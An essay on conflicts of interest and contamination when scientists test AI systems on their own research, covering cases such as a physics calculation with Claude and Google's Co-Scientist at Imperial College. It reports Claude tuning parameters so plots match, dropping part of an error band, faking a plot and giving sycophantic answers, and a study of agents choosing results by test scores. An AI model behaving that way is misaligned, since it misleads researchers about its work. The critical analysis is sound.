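# Conflicts of interest when scientists judge AI outputs built on their own work

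## When scientists test AI on their own research

Scientists often test AI systems on their own work. They give a system a problem they have already solved, data from their own laboratory or a question from a paper they wrote, then tell colleagues or the public how well it did. Such a trial is an informal capability evaluation, which is a test of what a system can do, without a fixed protocol and usually with one expert and a few prompts. The source author is the scientist who produced the paper, data or research question from which the output came. Outsiders rely on source authors' accounts because few other people can tell whether a calculation in particle physics or an interpretation of a gene screen is right. But because the research is their own, source authors also have a stake in the result and a good deal of control over it.

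In *Vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) described taking Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation using only text prompts. The account appeared in March 2026 as a guest post on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose this problem because it resembled a second-year graduate student's project, the kind "where I know the answer and can check every step". The work produced a paper after two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz concluded that current models work at the level of a second-year graduate student and that Claude had made the research ten times faster.

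Schwartz criticizes Claude in places. Claude had adjusted parameters so that plots would match, and had dropped one component of an error band because it looked too large. It had also based the whole paper on a wrong formula, carried over from a different physical system, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm the error. But both figures in the speed comparison come from Schwartz, who reported that the job took two weeks with Claude and estimated that it would have taken three to five months without AI. That is a speedup of roughly six to eleven times, so "tenfold" is near the top of Schwartz's own range.

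### Five roles, often one person

Schwartz did five jobs in this test that different people could have done:

- The supplier of the source provides the paper, data or problem. Schwartz chose a follow-up to established work in his own specialty.
- The author of the prompt decides what to tell the system. Schwartz had a rule against pasting in his own calculations, but he did tell Claude which part of the central formula was wrong and what to derive instead. He also noticed that under pressure Claude would give the answer he seemed to want, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.
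- The holder of the answer knows what a correct output looks like. Schwartz had no finished solution in a drawer, only the confidence that he could do the calculation himself and would recognise a mistake. (The Imperial College London microbiologists who tried Google's AI co-scientist, by contrast, had already answered their question in the laboratory.)
- The grader compares the output with that answer and says how good it is.
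- The reporter tells everyone else.

Each job can help a weak system get a good report, even when the scientist is honest. The scientist may choose an easy problem, include a clue in the prompt, define the answer so loosely that several outputs fit it, grade generously, or leave failures out of the report.

The roles can also be divided among people who are close to one another. Anthropic's post *How Scientists Are Using Claude to Accelerate Research and Discovery* (January 2026) describes the laboratory of Iain Cheeseman, a biologist at MIT. The laboratory switches off thousands of genes in human cells, photographs the cells, and uses software to group the genes whose loss does similar damage. A person then has to work out what the genes in each group have in common. Matteo Di Bernardo, a doctoral student, built a Claude-based tool for this, MozzareLLM, modelled on the way Cheeseman interprets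 such groups. Cheeseman told Anthropic that Claude keeps finding connections he had missed and that they hold up when checked. Di Bernardo wrote the prompts, Cheeseman judged the outputs, and Anthropic reported his judgment. But the tool follows Cheeseman's own way of reasoning, so when he agrees with an output he is to some extent agreeing with himself.

According to the same post, Claude beat other models in testing because it recognised an RNA-modification pathway that they had dismissed as noise. In May, *Brieflow* (Di Bernardo, Kern and colleagues, 2026), whose last author is Cheeseman, reported a fuller comparison of three models on 11 gene groups with published interpretations. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each got 10 right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 9. The only group that all three missed had RNA modification as its published label. These were later model versions,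 and the group may not be the one in the January post, so the paper does not refute the post. But Claude's tie with GPT-5.2 shows how one striking success can suggest an advantage that a fuller comparison does not find.

That missed group also shows how much a model's score depends on who decides the correct answer. The models named cell-cycle and chromatin regulation, and more of the group's genes belonged to those processes than to RNA modification, the group's label. The label may have been too narrow, but the scoring treated it as correct. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic has made a related complaint that some existing benchmarks grade models against individual scientists' conclusions, which depend on those scientists' choices of method.

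One company can also fill all five roles. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made by the company's own model and tested in the company's new laboratory. Two weeks later, Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported on the dispute that followed. Different employees may well have done the prompting and the grading, but they all worked for a company with a financial stake in the result.

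### Conflict of interest and bias

Much medical writing uses the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a scientist testing AI, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the system can do. The secondary interest might be money, a career or attachment to a theory.

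Bias is a systematic error that pushes judgements in the same direction, whereas a conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not any error follows. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* notes that no particular behaviour has to occur. Official wording often blurs this distinction. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that only 19 of the 54 medical guideline manuals that deal with disclosure define the term. One of the 19, from the AAFP, refers to conditions in which a secondary interest actually does influence judgement unduly, so anyone declaring a conflict under that definition would also be admitting to bias.

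Bias can also arise when no money is involved. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post that predates the current models, describes how researchers with high hopes for machine learning assume they made a mistake and adjust their model when it does badly, but believe the results when it does well. Anyone coaching a chatbot through a problem could do the same. Schwartz, to his credit, rechecked plots that looked right and found that Claude had faked one.

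Secondary interests are mainly financial or intellectual. Financial interests include fees, shares and gifts in kind, such as the free computing credits that Anthropic gives to prominent researchers. An intellectual interest is a non-financial stake in a claim, such as having proposed it or defended it in print. Whether an intellectual interest can amount to a conflict of interest is disputed. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, say that in itself it does not. They offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict of interest. A person could in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of disciplinary training. A conflict pushes in a predictable direction, as industry funding does towards the sponsor's product, and its influence can spread well beyond one individual. They also worry about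 institutions treating convictions as conflicts, and cite an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees in which every exclusion for an "intellectual conflict" led to a decision that favoured industry.

However, *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* notes that the Institute of Medicine counts the desire for professional advancement and personal recognition among secondary interests. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* summarises the view of the ethicist Lipworth, who also accepts that interests can be non-financial and holds that the problem is their incompatibility with other duties.

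Bero and Grundy seem right that the direction of bias is hard to predict when scientists testify about AI. An output that reproduces a scientist's hypothesis makes the hypothesis look better, but a machine that gets there in two days also makes the scientist's years of work look less valuable. A reader therefore cannot discount all praise from source authors by a fixed amount. However, Bero and Grundy's first rule gives a different result here than in their own examples, because a source author who cannot stop having written the paper can still let someone else grade the output. The conflict comes from being both author and grader, and separating those roles removes much of it without excluding the person who knows most. That is a good reason to use the broader definition, which also covers intellectual interests.

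Conflicts also differ in severity, which the Institute of Medicine judges by how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The likelihood depends partly on how much discretion the person has. Schwartz had almost unlimited discretion over what counted as success, much more than a grader with 11 labels to match.

### Terms from clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with interested judges for a long time, and four of their terms are useful here.

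A control arm is the part of a trial that goes without the treatment, or gets a different one, so that researchers can see what would have happened anyway. Di Bernardo and colleagues made one for MozzareLLM by scrambling which genes belonged to which group and running the tool on the scrambled groups. The tool gave high-confidence interpretations to 73 of 227 real groups (32.2%) and 1 of 256 scrambled groups (0.4%). It therefore does not produce confident labels for just any list of genes, which addresses much of the reason to distrust a confidence level that a language model attaches to its own answer. The control does not test whether the confident labels are correct. Schwartz's test had no control arm. It could have used a graduate student working on the same problem, or Schwartz working with a weaker model.

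Blinding means keeping a person in a study from knowing something that could sway them, usually which treatment a patient received. In an AI test, it would hide which system or human wrote an answer. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, list up to 11 groups that a trial can blind, from patients to manuscript writers, and treat blinding as a matter of degree. Di Bernardo and colleagues state that their investigators were not blinded because blinding does not apply to a computational reanalysis of published data. That seems fair for most of their work. But to compare the three models, someone had to decide whether a model's phrase meant the same as the published label, or set a rule for deciding it. A colleague could have done that with the models' names hidden.

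The outcome assessor in a trial decides how well a participant did. In an AI test, this is the grader. Monaghan and colleagues distinguish assessors from adjudicators, who confirm that an outcome meets criteria the researchers set beforehand. Even critics who doubt that patients and doctors always need blinding mostly agree that assessors do.

Registration means publicly fixing the question, the outcome and the analysis before anyone knows the results. Schwartz first gave all the leading models the entire task in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then switched to step-by-step coaching, which worked. If he had registered the single-prompt test, its failure would have been the main result, and the coached run would have been a second study with a different question. Schwartz told readers about the failure, but a less scrupulous researcher might not have. However, *Scientists should use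 AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls registration's record in other sciences spotty.

### What a favourable report is worth

How far should a favourable report move someone who reads it? The likelihood ratio gives a measure. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{favourable report} \mid \text{system is capable})}{P(\text{favourable report} \mid \text{system is not capable})}$$

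A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information. To use the ratio, a reader converts the prior probability (the probability before the report) to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

As an illustration, suppose a capable system earns a favourable report 90% of the time. An incapable one earns it 5% of the time in a strict test and 50% of the time in a loose one. Suppose also that the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is capable, or odds of 1 to 4.

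| | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report if capable | 90% | 90% |
| Favourable report if not capable | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.8 |
| Probability of capability after a favourable report | about 82% | about 31% |
| Probability of capability after an unfavourable report | about 3% | about 5% |

Of 100 systems, 20 are capable, and 18 of those earn praise under either test. Of the 80 incapable systems, 4 earn praise under the strict test and 40 under the loose one. So 18 of the 22 systems praised under the strict test are capable, compared with 18 of the 58 praised under the loose test. The difference comes entirely from the incapable systems, and each of the five roles can increase the number of those that earn praise.

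The last row of the table is less obvious. A loose test makes praise worthless as evidence but weakens criticism much less, because a system that fails even a generous test probably lacks the ability. By the same logic, the faults Schwartz lists are better evidence than his overall verdict, at least if his interests favour praise.

It also matters which claim the ratio is about. Schwartz's experience supports the claim that Claude can do this calculation when an expert checks every step for two weeks, but it is evidence against the unqualified claim that Claude can do this calculation, at least for the models of late 2025.

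A weak test does not show that the system is incapable. In the example, the loose report still raised the probability from 20% to 31%. A reader who learns that a test was loose should lower their estimate towards the prior, but not below it. The prior may already be high because of other evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designs proteins that bind chosen targets at least as well as leading human experts do, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds. Someone who starts at 80% because of such results ends up at about 88% after the same loose report.

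Evidence from loose reports can also accumulate. If five independent reports each have a ratio of 1.8, their combined ratio is about 19, slightly higher than that of a single strict test. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent, and five testimonials aren't independent if one company picked them all for its website.

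## How the answer can reach the model before the test

An AI system may give the right answer because it worked the answer out or because of contamination, which means that the answer or strong clues to it were already in the model's training data, search results, attached files or prompt. Source authors run a particular risk of contaminating a test because they have usually published some of the steps that led to their finding, they choose what the system reads, and they write the question knowing the answer.

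Contamination is a matter of degree. In the crudest case, an attached file contains the answer and the system repeats it. In a subtler case, the system receives several published facts from which it can easily infer the answer. Scientists get credit for such inferences, so a system that makes one has done something useful, though less than a system that reaches the answer without being given those facts. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, two microbiologists at Imperial College London, ran a test of Google's Co-Scientist that led to a dispute over how close the facts it received had brought it to the answer.

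### The biology

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Its DNA sits in a head, called a capsid, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most tails fit only one species of bacterium, or only some of its strains.

Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that use phages for transport. When a phage becomes active, the island copies itself and leaves in particles built from the phage's parts. Most PICIs take both the capsid and the tail. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Penadés's group, described a family that makes its own small capsids and takes only the tail. The researchers named its members capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs.

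In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found nearly identical copies of one cf-PICI in seven bacterial species from five genera. That spread is hard to explain if a tail fits only one species. Their explanation is that bursting cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Phages make more tails than they need, so a capsid can pick up a loose one outside the cell, and that tail determines which species the capsid can enter.

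The team took years to see this. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés said phage biologists had always assumed that infected cells release complete particles. When an island copied and packaged itself but did not transfer, the team blamed the receiving bacteria and tried other strains. Then a student deleted the dormant phages in an *E. coli* strain one at a time. Removing one stopped the transfer, but the island still became active, which suggested that one phage could activate the island while another supplied the tails.

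### The test

Costa's laboratory had first asked Co-Scientist how bacteria begin conjugation, in which one cell passes DNA directly to another. The system offered five hypotheses, and checking even the best would have taken months. Penadés saw that they could test the system more quickly by asking it a question whose answer the team had already found but not yet published.

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that then ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and one runs a tournament that ranks them. The researchers asked it how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that after two days the top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, and that this "precisely matched"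 the main finding of the laboratory study. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) assesses the top five hypotheses and concludes that AI can act as a "creative engine".

### Training data and web search

A language model can reproduce some of the text it was trained on, so if that text included the answer to a test question, a correct output may show only that the model remembers it. In this case, the finding itself was almost certainly not in the training text. The team wanted to patent the hybrid particles, which might deliver DNA to a wider range of bacteria than ordinary phages can, and Costa said that they kept the manuscript private until they had filed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* also stresses that the result was unpublished.

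But the secrecy covered the finding and not the clues to it, and four of those were already in print or common knowledge:

- Cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages. That is in the title of the 2023 paper, and the 2022 preprint of *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* had been online since September of that year. Schmidt, Faith and Secor (2023), in *PICI thieves*, repeated the point in a commentary.
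- Similar elements occur in several species. Alqurainy and colleagues listed *Salmonella*, *Shigella* and *Klebsiella* among the bacteria with signs of them.
- The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Phage biologists have known this for decades.
- Capsids and tails can join outside a cell. According to Penadés, researchers showed 50 or 60 years ago that they could mix phages without capsids and phages without tails and get infectious particles.

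The first three clues are enough to infer the top-ranked hypothesis. An element that borrows its tails and is found in many species has probably borrowed many kinds of tail. Penadés reconstructed the system's reasoning in much the same way and said that "everything was there" in the clues.

Co-Scientist also impressed him with a more specific suggestion, which was to look at two proteins, the adaptor and the connector, that join the capsid to the tail. The team knew from its own unpublished work that swapping them changes which tails a capsid can use. But the 2023 paper has a diagram of the cf-PICI genes that labels both proteins. If the system's hypothesis already involved the tails, it could have picked out the proteins that attach them without any information about the swaps.

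A system that searches the web while it works can find a paper that its model never saw in training. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* confirms that Co-Scientist drew on web searches, research papers and databases. The question also contained the name "capsid-forming PICI", which Alqurainy and colleagues coined, so anyone who searches for it is likely to find their paper.

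A system may not use an answer even if it can find it. After the team posted its laboratory results as a preprint, it put the question to other AI systems again. Penadés recalled that one of them found the preprint and still gave a wrong answer. A search for possible leaks therefore shows what a system could have copied, which may be more than it did copy. The references that a system cites can narrow this down. Co-Scientist listed about 15 papers for the tail hypothesis, all of them real, and Penadés regretted that the team had left such lists out of its preprint. A list is imperfect evidence, because a model can come up with an idea first and find supporting papers afterwards, but it would at least show whether the system cited the 2023 paper.

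### Attached files

Scientists often attach background papers to a prompt. Co-Scientist can take hundreds of them, as well as long documents written for the task. An expert's selection alone helps the system a lot, because it narrows the many thousands of papers on phages to the few that matter.

Accounts differ on what the Imperial team gave the system. Gottweis and colleagues, in *Nature*, call it "minimal background information". Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* reports that the system received the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its reference list. A news item reposted by HEAL Security describes the input as previously published background. New Scientist reported that the researchers had given the system their 2023 paper on tail stealing. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, which the system had put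 together.

These accounts are all compatible with the team having withheld its unpublished data and supplied published background. They differ mainly over how much background is "minimal". That hardly matters for the 2023 paper, because Co-Scientist could get at the paper's central finding whether the team attached it, listed it as a reference or left it out entirely. The word "minimal" may fairly describe the length of the input, but it gives a poor idea of how much help the input contained.

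The introduction is more worrying because the version eventually published states the top-ranked hypothesis in slightly different words. In it, He and colleagues write that they had hypothesised that cf-PICIs spread by forming capsids "that can associate with non-helper phage tails" (a helper phage is the one that activates the island). If the system received this version, it could have copied its answer, and the test would show very little.

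It probably received a different one. The sentence gives away the idea that the team was keeping secret, and Costa was confident that the system had never had access to it. Penadés also said that the other AI systems got the same input and that none of them gave the right answer, which would be odd if the input contained it. This evidence is limited because one system later missed the answer even after finding the preprint, but a sentence in the prompt is harder to overlook than one somewhere in a search result. The input most likely contained the decisive published clue but not the conclusion.

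The published introduction also presents the tail hypothesis as an idea the team formed from its earlier studies and then investigated, but in the interview Penadés described years of confusion that ended with a surprise in the laboratory. Scientific papers often tidy up the order of events, and the interview is probably closer to what happened. But if the hypothesis really did follow naturally from the earlier studies, a system that had those studies needed to add little to reach it.

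### A question written by someone who knows the answer

A prompt can contain clues to the answer even when no files are attached. Someone who knows the answer also knows which facts matter, which terms to use and which complications to leave out, and can reveal all of this in the prompt without meaning to.

Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that Penadés and Costa's team designed the question. The question was natural, and the team had been thinking about it for years. It does not mention a variety of tails, but it assumes that cf-PICIs move between species and directs attention to what sets them apart from other islands, which is that they need only a tail.

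The researchers may also have helped the system by leaving information out. If Horizons is right about the input, it did not include the many failed attempts to transfer islands into other strains. Those failures had led the team to suspect the receiving bacteria, and might have led the system to suspect them too. When source authors prepare a clean summary of a problem, they remove the false leads that made it hard, and they may no longer remember all of them. When an interviewer asked which experiments the system would have spared the team, Costa answered that people tend to forget the failed ones.

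Gary Peltz of Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis. He told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that his single prompt was "carefully prepared" and specified both the area (epigenomic effects, which are changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence) and the experimental method. This was good practice for his purpose, because he wanted new treatments and had no known answer to give away. In a test of what the system can do by itself, a prompt prepared this way would make a correct answer less impressive.

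A question's wording can greatly weaken the evidence that a correct answer provides. Suppose a capable system ranks the right mechanism first 90% of the time, and an incapable one picks at random among the plausible mechanisms. If an open question leaves 100 mechanisms in play, the incapable system is right 1% of the time, and a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favor of capability. If the wording narrows the field to 10, the incapable system is right 10% of the time, and the same answer has a ratio of only 9. Nobody knows how far the Imperial question narrowed the field, and the people who wrote it are poorly placed to judge because they can no longer look at the problem without knowing the answer.

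### Sycophancy

Schwartz noticed sycophancy in Claude. One cause of sycophancy is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Sycophancy can contaminate a test only if the user's view is visible to the model. An attached introduction that argues for one side can reveal that view, as can a question that presupposes its answer, but the greatest danger is in the follow-up messages. A scientist who rejects three wrong answers and warms to the fourth reveals a good deal about the answer they expect.

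The researchers' reactions are unlikely to explain the match at Imperial, because the tail hypothesis was in Co-Scientist's first set of answers, before the researchers had reacted to anything. Co-Scientist had not explained how a capsid comes to meet a foreign tail, so they later objected that the hypothesis made no sense without an account of how the particles form. Penadés described its reply as "crap". A system that was inferring the answer from its users' reactions should have done better, although this kind of objection reveals little about the answer.

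A second test that Penadés mentioned carries more risk of leaking the answer to the model. Plasmids are small loops of DNA that move between bacteria, and a plasmid with the right short sequence could travel inside phages. The question was why so few plasmids have that sequence. The team's unpublished answer was roughly that a plasmid does better if it does not move too much. Penadés said Co-Scientist's hypotheses were "pretty cool, but they were wrong". Most of the literature treats plasmids as selfish elements that spread whenever they can, and the system had reasoned from that assumption. The researchers then told it that it was ignoring the possibility that plasmids are not really selfish, and at the time of the interview they were waiting for its reply.

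If the reply contained the team's answer, it would be tempting to count it as a second success, reached with a little guidance. But the guidance was most of the answer. To find out how much a hint of this kind contributes, researchers could put the same question to fresh copies of the system, with half of the prompts leaning towards answer A and half towards a rival answer, B:

$$\text{effect of the hint} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{user favours A}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{user favours B})$$

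A system that ignores its user's views scores 0, and one that always adopts them scores 1. A system can score above 0 without flattering the user, because an expert's opinion is evidence that a sensible colleague would take into account. Whether the system is flattering the user or weighing evidence doesn't matter for a capability test, because the answer came from the user either way.

### The same input in other models

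The comparison of Co-Scientist with other systems is the closest thing the Imperial test has to a control arm. Gottweis and colleagues report in *Cell* that they benchmarked it against other language models. In the interview, Costa named Gemini and ChatGPT among them. Penadés said that none of their answers included the idea that cf-PICIs switch between different tails. Some came fairly close. One suggestion was that cf-PICIs use a single kind of tail that can inject DNA into many species. Penadés objected that this would work equally well for any other island that travels in phage particles, so it could not explain what is special about cf-PICIs.

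This comparison is evidence in Co-Scientist's favour, because the other systems should have found the answer too if the input had made it obvious. It is also more relevant than the ratings in the *Nature* paper, which came from experts who had set the goals themselves. However, it does not show why Co-Scientist did better. Co-Scientist spent two days on the problem, searched the web and generated many hypotheses before ranking them. As Costa pointed out, it also produced much fuller reports than the others, which gives a reader more chances to find a match. An ordinary chatbot that had run for as long and offered as many hypotheses might have found the answer too.

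### Evidence from the match

The test supports the claim that an AI system of early 2025 could combine published facts into a correct hypothesis that specialists had missed for years, and rank it above its other ideas. This is a useful ability, which Penadés similarly described as "connecting the dots" more than thinking of something completely new.

His explanation is that the system was unbiased, whereas he and his colleagues knew too much. I doubt this because in the plasmid test, Co-Scientist adopted the literature's bias, which led it to the wrong answer. A simpler explanation fits both results. The system follows most of the published evidence, which pointed towards the right answer for cf-PICIs and away from it for plasmids. Two tests are very little evidence for this, and we can learn little from them about the much stronger models that came later. But they are a reason to ask, before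 any such test, which answer the existing literature favours.

The match is weaker evidence that the system can produce ideas with no basis in the literature. The most original part of the team's discovery is that cells release capsids without tails, which then join with tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist did not propose this, and it could not supply a mechanism when the researchers asked for one.

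The test also doesn't support comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' decade. Penadés was almost ready to publish on the capsid-forming islands in 2010, but a senior colleague warned him that people would dismiss them as defective phages. The researchers spent much of the following decade showing that the islands are real and how they work, and Co-Scientist started with those results. The researchers also had to prove their hypothesis in the laboratory. Costa guessed that a good hypothesis at the outset might cut the share of failed experiments from 90% to 50% and save six months to a year, which would be valuable but far less than a decade.

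One of the other four hypotheses may turn out to be better evidence. Co-Scientist suggested that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, without using a phage. Neither Penadés nor Costa had considered this, although Costa is an expert on conjugation. They wrote to Eduardo Rocha, who studies both conjugation and elements of this kind, and he had not considered it either, so none of them could have leaked the idea through the prompt. The team has begun experiments, and if the suggestion proves correct, it will be much harder to explain by contamination from the source authors than the tail hypothesis is.

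### Checks that would separate the explanations

Researchers can find out where an answer came from by changing the input and running the system again. The table shows what should happen to the rate of correct answers under four explanations of the Imperial match. Web search is off in every row.

| Change to the input | The answer was in the input | The system combined clues in the input | The system knew the clues from training | The question's wording gave the answer away |
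|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete any sentence that contains the answer | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Delete the 2023 paper and every mention of its finding | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Send only the question | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Have someone who does not know the answer write the question | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls |

Each version of the input needs several runs, because these systems can give different answers to the same input. Removing a clue may also lower the rate without bringing it to zero, since several explanations can be partly true at once. Suppose that Co-Scientist ranked the tail hypothesis first in 12 of 20 runs with the full input and in 2 of 20 without the 2023 paper. That would be good evidence that the ranking depended mostly on the paper. If the count stayed at 12, the system either did not need the clue or had already learned it in training.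 To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers could replace the name "capsid-forming PICI" with an invented one and disguise the other details that identify the element, which would make it harder for the model to draw on the paper from its training.

Deleting the sentences that contain the answer may not remove it, since the same idea can appear elsewhere in other words. A colleague can check the input for such paraphrases, and when there are many papers, software can discard any background text that paraphrases the authors' hypothesis.

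The source authors could describe the puzzling observation to a biologist from another field and let that person write the prompt. They should not improve it afterwards. The prompt may well be worse than one they would have written, and the system may do worse on it. But a scientist who brings an unsolved problem to AI also has to write the question without knowing the answer, so the result would be closer to what such a scientist can expect.

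The most informative check would be to give the same input to other phage biologists. If 15 out of 20 came up with the tail hypothesis within two days, the input practically contained the answer, and Co-Scientist did what most specialists could do. If only one did, the system achieved something rare. Some informal evidence already supports the second outcome, because phage biologists had been able to read the 2023 paper for about two years and Penadés's team still believed that it had the idea to itself. This evidence is inconclusive, because reading a paper is different from working on a specific question with the relevant background.

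Some of these checks are no longer possible for the Imperial test. Phage biologists have read about tail piracy, and newer models may have learned about it in training. The comparison with other biologists has to happen while the finding is still secret, so only the source authors can arrange it. Researchers could still test Gemini 2.0 with search switched off, but probably only with Google's help. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that other scientists could not readily replicate the work without Google because it takes so much computing power.

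## Choosing the questions and reporting the successes

A test free of contamination can still mislead if outsiders hear only about the successful attempts. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) deliberately states the disputed claim in loose terms: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research tasks "with some non-trivial success rate". A single announced success is weak evidence of that rate, which also depends on the attempts that nobody announced.

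### Four chances to select

Source authors, and the companies and journals around them, can select at four points:

- They choose the problem. The Imperial microbiologists put at least three questions to Co-Scientist, and the one that became a paper is the only one it is known to have answered correctly.
- They decide how often to run it. A poor answer is a natural reason to try again.
- They decide which output counts. A system that returns five ranked hypotheses has five chances to match the answer, unless the scientist has ruled beforehand that only the top one matters.
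- They decide what to publish. A laboratory whose test fails has little reason to write it up.

Honest people can do all of this without noticing. Suppose each output has a probability *p* of matching the right answer by luck. It misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent outputs all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one lucky match}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 5% chance of a lucky match, the results are:

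| What could match | Number of tries | Chance of at least one lucky match |
|---|---|---|
| The top hypothesis from one run | 1 | 5% |
| Any of five ranked hypotheses | 5 | 23% |
| Any of five hypotheses in any of three runs | 15 | 54% |
| The same, on either of two problems | 30 | 79% |
| The top hypothesis in any of 50 laboratories that each try once | 50 | 92% |

If a capable system's top hypothesis would match 90% of the time and an incapable system's 5% of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 18. If any of five hypotheses may count, an incapable system would get a match about 23% of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed about 4.4 even if a capable system always got one. If a reader knows only that at least one of 50 laboratories got a match, the ratio is below 1.1, and the report is almost no evidence that the system is capable. The same 50 trials would settle the question if every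 laboratory reported its result, because an incapable system would produce two or three matches and a capable one about 45.

The formula assumes independent tries. Five hypotheses from one run are often similar, and reruns tend to repeat earlier answers, so the true figure for a single laboratory is probably between 5% and the one in the table. The 5% is also invented. Scientists could estimate the real figure with decoy answers, but they rarely do. Co-Scientist's tail hypothesis was ranked first, so nobody needs to discount that match because of the other four hypotheses.

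Someone who knows the number of tries can correct for it. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refines a hypothesis about human behaviour up to *T* times and accepts a version only if its p-value is below the usual threshold divided by *T* (the Bonferroni correction). With five refinements, a 5% threshold becomes 1%, which brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to about 5%. But the correction covers only the refinements of one starting idea, and a system that starts from many ideas has many more chances of a false alarm. A source author has a harder problem, because no one can correct for failures in other laboratories without knowing about them.

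### The expert rating of Co-Scientist

The *Nature* paper on Co-Scientist includes expert ratings for a set of research goals, not just one success. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 goals in their own fields. For 11 of these, the experts who wrote them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, two versions of Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1 from 1 (best) to 4. Gottweis and colleagues report that the experts preferred Co-Scientist, which had a mean rank of 2.36.

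Random ranking would give a mean rank of 2.5, or an average total of 27.5 over 11 goals. Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26, and random ranking would do at least this well roughly 40% of the time. Co-Scientist did come first of the four, but the four mean ranks have to average 2.5, so one of them will nearly always be a little lower. Depending on how the experts had ranked Co-Scientist on the four unrated goals, its mean over all 15 could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 2.8.

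Co-Scientist also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09, about the midpoint of the scale). Gottweis and colleagues rightly call the ratings subjective and the evaluation too small for reliable conclusions. Given these results, Co-Scientist could be considerably better than the other three systems or no better at all.

The methods section states that the rating was "explicitly blinded", which removes one source of bias because the experts did not know which model had written each output. The paper also calls the experts independent, but they were independent only of the systems, having set the questions themselves. The choice of rival systems may also have helped the paper's own system. In an automated comparison, the paper found that two newer models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing, but the experts ranked neither.

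Experts also helped choose the drugs for the paper's laboratory tests. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates. The team tested five, and three inhibited the cancer cells. In a second round, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Three out of five is the success rate of the system and the oncologists together, which is useful to anyone who plans to use Co-Scientist with an oncologist. To separate their contributions, the team could have tested five more drugs drawn at random from the same 30.

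### A controlled test of selection

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much it matters if whoever chooses the result to report has already seen the scores. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out a machine-learning study from the idea to the finished paper. In such a study, researchers fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to see how well the chosen version works. Choosing by test score is cheating, because the score then no longer shows how the model will do on new data.

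Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the programs could not have seen it in training. In this task, a model learns a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers took 20 research projects and, from each, five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Each program then chose the best candidate, ten times per project. For a second set of 200 trials, the researchers reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A program that chose by training and validation results would have made the same choices in both sets.

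| Share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
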